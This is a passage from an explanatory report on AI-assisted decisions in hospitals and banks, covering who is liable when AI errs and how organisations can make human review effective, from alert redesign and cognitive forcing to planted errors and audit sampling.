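The standard of care can also change as technology spreads. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. By the same reasoning, a hospital could one day be negligent for not using an AI that reliably finds bleeds.

### When the employer pays

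Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer itself was careful. This gives the patient a defendant with money, but only if an employee was negligent, and it may not cover the many doctors in American hospitals who are independent contractors.

The nurse who reasonably gave the dose on the screen was not negligent, so the hospital cannot be liable for an employee's negligence. The patient would have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example by never testing the software on people with weak kidneys. A bank that sets an impossible quota is careless in a similar way. But a rejected loan applicant has mainly lost money, and courts in many countries limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Data protection and discrimination law may help the applicant more.

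### Product liability and the provider

The patient may have a simpler claim against the company that made the software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. If the company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one seems likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

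Two provisions are particularly relevant when someone reviewed the software's output. The company's liability to the patient is not reduced because someone else, such as the nurse, also made a mistake, and the company cannot exclude that liability by contract. By contrast, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

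European companies may still argue that their software was not defective. A system that misreads 1% of scans is not defective for that reason alone, because the test is whether it provides the safety people are entitled to expect. A provider could say that it sold an advisory tool whose output experts were meant to check. The patient could reply that courts must consider foreseeable use, and that experts' tendency to accept wrong recommendations is so well known that the AI Act mentions it.

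The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it does not help a rejected loan applicant. It also does not normally apply to a hospital that only uses the software. The Commission proposed another directive to make negligence involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The American Medical Association's liability shield

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA would place responsibility on AI manufacturers and vendors, and on hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

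The proposal follows a framework from October that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that it also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's legal costs.

The case for a shield is strongest when a physician has little control. A triage system may misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing, or a treatment recommendation may look plausible but rest on an outdated diagnosis that the doctor cannot check. If the hospital also requires the doctor to use the system, the doctor could become a moral crumple zone. Moving the cost to the vendor would place it on an organisation that can fix the fault. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that "you can't just hold the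 end user responsible".

But negligence law already protects a doctor who could not reasonably have noticed the error, so in principle immunity would change the result only for careless doctors. Supporters of immunity can reply that courts do not apply the principle perfectly. Defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a doctor who wins, and mock jurors found against radiologists more often when an AI had flagged the finding they missed. The mock-juror result is a good argument for telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms, which is a much smaller change than immunity.

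A shield could also weaken the incentive to check, depending on what "as intended" means. If a vendor's instructions require doctors to verify every output, a doctor who accepts one without looking has not used the product as intended and gets no protection. If the phrase only means using the product on the right kind of patient, the shield could protect a doctor who accepts outputs without checking them.

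Patients might be worse off too. If the doctor is immune and a licence protects the developer, as in Alabama, an injured patient may have nobody to sue. The AMA's insurance requirement would ensure a liable vendor could pay, but it would not make the vendor liable. Lawmakers would have to make vendors liable before they protected doctors, or at the same time.

The AMA's wider position makes its request for a liability shield harder to defend. AMA policy is that AI tools must work at the direction of the treating physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. If physicians want the final decision because they can catch the AI's mistakes, they have to accept some liability for those they could have caught. The two positions are compatible only if the shield is limited to errors that no careful physician could have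 detected.

The wording would also have to protect doctors who reject the AI's advice for good reasons. If a law shielded doctors who followed a wrong recommendation but left those who overrode a correct one to face a jury, it would encourage doctors to follow the AI to protect themselves legally.

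## What organisations can do, and how well it works

The law mostly leaves organisations to work out how to make review effective. This is hard because rubber-stamping and habitual override seem to need opposite remedies. If a hospital urges its radiologists to distrust the software, they may catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct labels. The better measures help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones, or avoid giving them cases where they can't.

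### Deciding which cases need a person

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) looked for the best way to divide work between people and an AI. Online participants judged whether statements were true, while a fact-checker based on GPT-4o estimated the probability that each one was. The estimates were calibrated, so of the statements rated 90% likely to be true, about 90% were.

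Anyone who simply follows a 90% estimate will be right 90% of the time. Asking a person is worthwhile only if they are right more often than that after seeing the estimate. In a first experiment, participants did better than the AI only when its estimate was between about 33% and 69%. Agarwal and colleagues then tested different ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
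| People, who always see the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

The last two results do not differ significantly. People helped because they received the cases the AI was unsure about, and seeing its estimate on those cases added almost nothing. When the AI was confident, people gave its estimate too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar reached a similar conclusion using data from Stanford University Hospital. They found that unless people's mistakes in using AI advice can be corrected, the best design gives most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and rarely to a person with AI help.

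These ways of dividing work between people and AI go out of date as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements sent to people would be much smaller, though still substantial, and overall accuracy would be only negligibly better than the AI's alone. The participants were untrained, however, and expert fact-checkers might add more.

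Automating the cases where the AI is confident has drawbacks that accuracy figures don't measure. Nobody reviews the AI's confident errors or listens to the people affected. A bank that lets software refuse loans whenever the software is confident is also making solely automated decisions, which carry legal duties.

A hospital can instead keep a person in every case and vary the amount of review. European breast-screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them detect cancers. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist and the reading workload fell by 44.3%.

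In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The AI group's result met the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common. This is some of the best evidence for any measure in this section because it comes from a large randomised trial of real patients. But the AI both sorted the examinations and helped radiologists read them, so the trial cannot show how much each use contributed.

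How much reading work the AI saves depends on how the hospital sets the system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calls the saving a configuration parameter, because the operator chooses the score above which an examination gets a second reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled several settings. One would have saved 44% of the reading work but missed a cancer that routine double reading found. Another would have saved 37% without missing any cancers found by double reading. Using the AI to request additional readings found more cancers, but increased the workload by 6% and the number of women called back for tests by 11.3%.

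*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for cases that need both a person and an AI. The person and the AI each decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In a simulation using more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving the AI's advice to one person.

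The method mainly corrects people's reluctance to accept good advice. When the AI was right and contradicted someone's first answer, that person switched only 34% of the time, whereas a tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. A tie-breaker can therefore choose a wrong answer that the first person had rejected.

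Overall, the method was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. By those figures, it reduces errors if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. The 53% threshold would be higher for a hospital if the errors the method lets through were more serious than those it prevents.

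It would also need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, judging by these datasets. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for this role. However, nobody in the simulation knew they were breaking a tie. A senior doctor who knows that a colleague and the AI disagree might decide differently.

### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

Hospitals that want to reduce habitual override can start by removing warnings that staff are right to override. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* tested a filter on reminders about shingles vaccination by switching it on and off over six weeks. Staff saw 3,541 reminders a week with the filter on and 6,124 with it off, a reduction of 42%. They ordered 326 vaccinations a week with it on and 331 with it off, not a significant difference. The removed reminders had therefore achieved very little. Six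 weeks is too short to show whether staff became more attentive to the remaining reminders.

A few bad alerts can cause many of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found that 11 of one institution's 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Doctors can often identify the useless ones. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed its doctors and then removed two alerts that were not critical to safety, including one that only flagged a drug as powerful.

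*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers judged clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system, and a redesign reduced the number of alerts by 75%, which would leave 12 per admission. If the redesign kept all of the roughly four significant alerts, about a third of those remaining would be clinically significant, up from one in 12. The centre would have to check that it had kept them, because a lower total doesn't show which alerts were removed.

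Ranking alerts by severity may help too. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites an older comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe drug-interaction warnings at the hospital whose software ranked alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the other. A rate of exactly 100% suggests that the software may have required doctors to comply before continuing, in which case it would not show that ranking improved their attention. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

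Organisations can also give the software the facts that doctors use to dismiss its warnings. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, hospital pharmacists examined each alert and contacted the doctor only if they thought the prescription should change. After the hospital added the drug's dose to the alert rules, doctors accepted 72.2% of the pharmacists' suggestions, up from 61.5%. Over the whole study, the pharmacists had to review 4,564 alerts but made only 1,070 suggestions, which spared doctors more than three-quarters of the interruptions.

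Better design also changes what doctors do. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, a randomised trial, compared a commercial alert recommending a beta-blocker (a heart drug) with a new, carefully designed one. Clinicians dismissed the commercial alert outright 72% of the time and the new one 38% of the time. They prescribed the drug after 14% of the new alerts and none of the commercial ones, although the trial included only 165 alerts. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert*, the share of sinusitis patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after a hospital system switched on a targeted alert.

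Sensible changes do not always work. Nurses at one hospital wrongly believed that they could not order flu vaccines themselves, so the hospital reworded its alert to say that they could. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* reports that the new wording made a negligible difference in a five-week randomised trial of the two versions. A short trial costs little and could save a hospital from adopting a redesign that does nothing.

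Reducing the number of alerts would save little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each. Five seconds is too short to consult a patient's records. Having fewer alerts would help mainly by letting staff spend longer on each one. The main drawback is that a removed alert might have prevented an injury.

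### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

Cognitive forcing is meant to reduce automation bias by making people think before they can follow the AI. The best-known test of it in AI-assisted decisions is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

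In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers classed all three requirements as cognitive forcing, although only the first requires people to record an answer before seeing the suggestion.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
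|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it chose the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | No suggestion |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. It made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these figures imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once, and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing seems to have helped people catch more of the AI's errors but also led them to reject more of its good advice. That is worthwhile only where following a wrong recommendation does more harm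 than rejecting a right one.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A satisfaction survey could therefore lead an organisation to choose a less effective design. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more and were keener to keep using it tended to do worse when it was wrong.

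Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Answering first also did not help doctors who listened to heart sounds in a 2026 study by Schlicker and colleagues. An organisation should not assume that the method will work on its own task, especially with reviewers who lack confidence in their first answer.

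Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making people judge each case themselves may still help preserve their skills, although it takes longer. It also gives the organisation a record of each first answer, which it needs to measure how often the AI's advice corrects reviewers and how often it misleads them.

### Telling reviewers when to doubt the output

A cue that marks doubtful outputs could reduce both uncritical acceptance and habitual override, because the reviewer can check those outputs and accept the others. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a cue. The group's earlier trial had found that trained physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had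 put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

Physicians in the control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic expectation of it, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

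The result is promising, but it does not show which kind of information helped, or whether physicians caught more wrong recommendations, used more right ones or did both. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may do well on errors that researchers planted but worse on real ones if all the models learned the same mistake from similar data. A green light on a wrong recommendation could make a physician less likely to check it. The method needs fairly little extra computing, since the hospital only has to run three more models for each recommendation.

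Telling people that an AI makes errors is even cheaper. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments in which people classified images of tissue from fictitious patients. The AI made systematic errors that people could have noticed without help. In the first experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when told that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong than when told that 80% were correct, although the two statements mean the same thing.

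A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later classified images without it. But in the third experiment, people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. A warning may reduce the harm from a bad system, but a hospital would do better to fix or remove the system. A hospital that tells radiologists their software is "96% accurate" could at least add that it misreads one scan in 25.

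### Training with failures and planted errors

Training can let people see a system fail before they rely on it. Manzey and colleagues found that people who had never seen their aid fail were especially likely to skip checks. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI make mistakes early followed its advice less, but they warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use it. Practice cases should therefore include plenty of correct outputs, and trainers should mark people down for rejecting these as well as for accepting wrong ones.

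Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not reliably tell whether it was helping or misleading them. They suggest teaching students about AI's limitations and having them work through cases with AI, followed by a teacher-led discussion. The proposal is reasonable, but the study did not test it.

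One training course is unlikely to keep people alert for years, so an organisation can also plant errors in their everyday work. Airports do this in baggage screening, where software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and soon afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. The screener gets practice at spotting something that almost never appears, and the airport learns how often screeners spot it. A hospital could do the same by giving radiologists old scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong labels. Anthropic similarly planted a dangerous command in its testers' coding sessions.

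Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and someone has to remove them before they affect a patient or a customer. They also have to resemble real errors. If they are too obvious, the organisation will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones, and if reviewers learn to recognise them, they may get better only at spotting tests. Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, though not when, because secret tests could make them feel that managers are trying to catch them out.

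### Measuring both failures together

An override rate alone does not show whether reviewers are doing well. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe drug interactions. But when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of the warnings concerned a single combination of anti-clotting drugs. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends monitoring response times, reasons and effects on safety as well as the override rate.

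To measure both failures, an organisation has to check samples of the outputs that reviewers overrode and of those they accepted. Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 recommendations, and credit officers override 500 of them. The true figures, which the bank does not know, are these:

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer overrides | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Officer accepts | 9,405 | 95 | 9,500 |

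The officers' catch rate is 300 out of 395, or 76%, and their false-override rate is 200 out of 9,605, or 2.1%. Auditors can estimate the top row quite well by examining 200 overrides, since both right and wrong recommendations are common among them. They should judge each file before seeing what the software and the officer decided, or they might be biased in the same way as the officer.

The bottom row is much harder to estimate. Only 1% of the accepted recommendations are wrong, so an audit of 200 will find about two. Roughly one such audit in seven will find none, which would make it seem that the officers caught every error. Even if the auditors find two, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong acceptances runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The officers could therefore have missed between 11 and 340 errors, which puts their catch rate between 47% and 96%.

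Planting errors solves much of this problem. If the bank plants 100 wrong recommendations and the officers catch 76, the confidence interval for the catch rate is about 66% to 84%. The auditors would have to examine around 1,700 accepted recommendations to get an equally precise answer. But planting errors measures only how well officers catch the kinds of error the bank thought to plant. The bank still has to audit real cases to discover other kinds and to estimate how often the software is wrong.

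Organisations should keep records like those used in credit underwriting. Lenders that use credit scores commonly log each override, record the officer's reason from a standard list and later compare how the loans performed. Suppose officers overrule the software to approve some applicants because it left out their yearly bonuses, and others because they are long-standing customers. If the first group repays as reliably as other borrowers and the second often defaults, the bank should add bonuses to the software's data and tell officers to stop making exceptions for long-standing customers.

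The bank can make this comparison only for loans it approves. To test its refusals, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but some of them would default, so it would have to limit the amounts. A cheaper but weaker check is for a second officer to reassess refused applications without seeing the first decision.

Without recorded reasons, an organisation may see a pattern but be unable to examine the decisions behind it. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently depending on the defendant's race, even when the risk score was the same. The state counted how often judges followed its recommendations, but did not ensure that their reasons for each decision could be audited. Researchers found the pattern only later, by analysing many cases together.

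### Time, authority and shared monitoring

None of these measures will help a reviewer who has too little time to read the files. The credit officer who receives 240 applications a day can read only 48, so the bank needs five officers to read them all. If it can't afford five, it should choose the 48 applications that most need a person's judgement and admit that the software decides the rest. This would be more honest than asking one officer to sign all 240, and would probably catch more errors.

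The amount of review a system needs can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. An organisation that compared only the systems' accuracy before buying one would miss this difference.

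Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. *From model failure to system harm* cites research that found a clinician's presence does not make oversight meaningful unless they have the knowledge and mental space to judge the output, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. A radiologist who sees the software mislabel five scans in a morning should be able to have it switched off as well as override the labels. The hospital also needs a plan for working without the software, or managers will be reluctant to let anyone stop it.

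Managers should not penalise a reviewer who had a good reason for an override that turned out badly, because fear of blame encourages reviewers to follow AI recommendations defensively. Managers can judge the reason by what the reviewer knew at the time, which is a form of process accountability. They should also ask reviewers to give reasons for a sample of the recommendations they accept.

Even a reviewer with time and authority sees only part of what a system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeds on brain scans, a radiologist would correct errors on individual scans as they occur. Someone else would track the system's performance over many scans and have it retrained or redesigned if necessary. A compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual requirements.

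Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation has to assign these tasks explicitly. One named person should be responsible for the system's performance and have the data to notice a decline and the power to suspend the system. Otherwise radiologists may assume that technical staff are monitoring it, while technical staff assume that radiologists would report a problem. The paper proposes a framework but does not test it, and acknowledges that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. The case for these staffing measures therefore rests mostly on reasoning from what goes wrong without them.

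One reason to share monitoring is that a change in a system's error rate is easier to detect across many cases. Suppose the rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A radiologist who reads 40 scans a week will encounter about four errors instead of two, which could easily be chance. In a group of hospitals that reads 4,000 scans a week, errors will rise from about 200 to 400, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can track changes across many patients and compare patient groups.

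To do this, they need some sign of which outputs are wrong. Later diagnoses are the best evidence but can take months to arrive. Overrides can be counted immediately, and a sudden change in their number is a reason to investigate. When the institution with 1,500 interruptive alerts tracked override rates over six months, the rates for three of the 11 worst alerts rose sharply. A doctor who saw one of those alerts a few times would have been unlikely to notice the increase.

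The deployer and the provider each have information that the other lacks. A hospital, for example, knows what happened to its patients and whether it has changed its scanners, while the provider can compare hospitals and find out whether a problem began with a software update. Their contract should require each to tell the other about suspected faults, and the hospital should keep its own figures in case the provider is slow to admit a problem. A small clinic that reads 40 scans a week cannot quickly detect a doubling of errors by itself, so it depends on the provider to pool its results with those of other clinics and report the findings.
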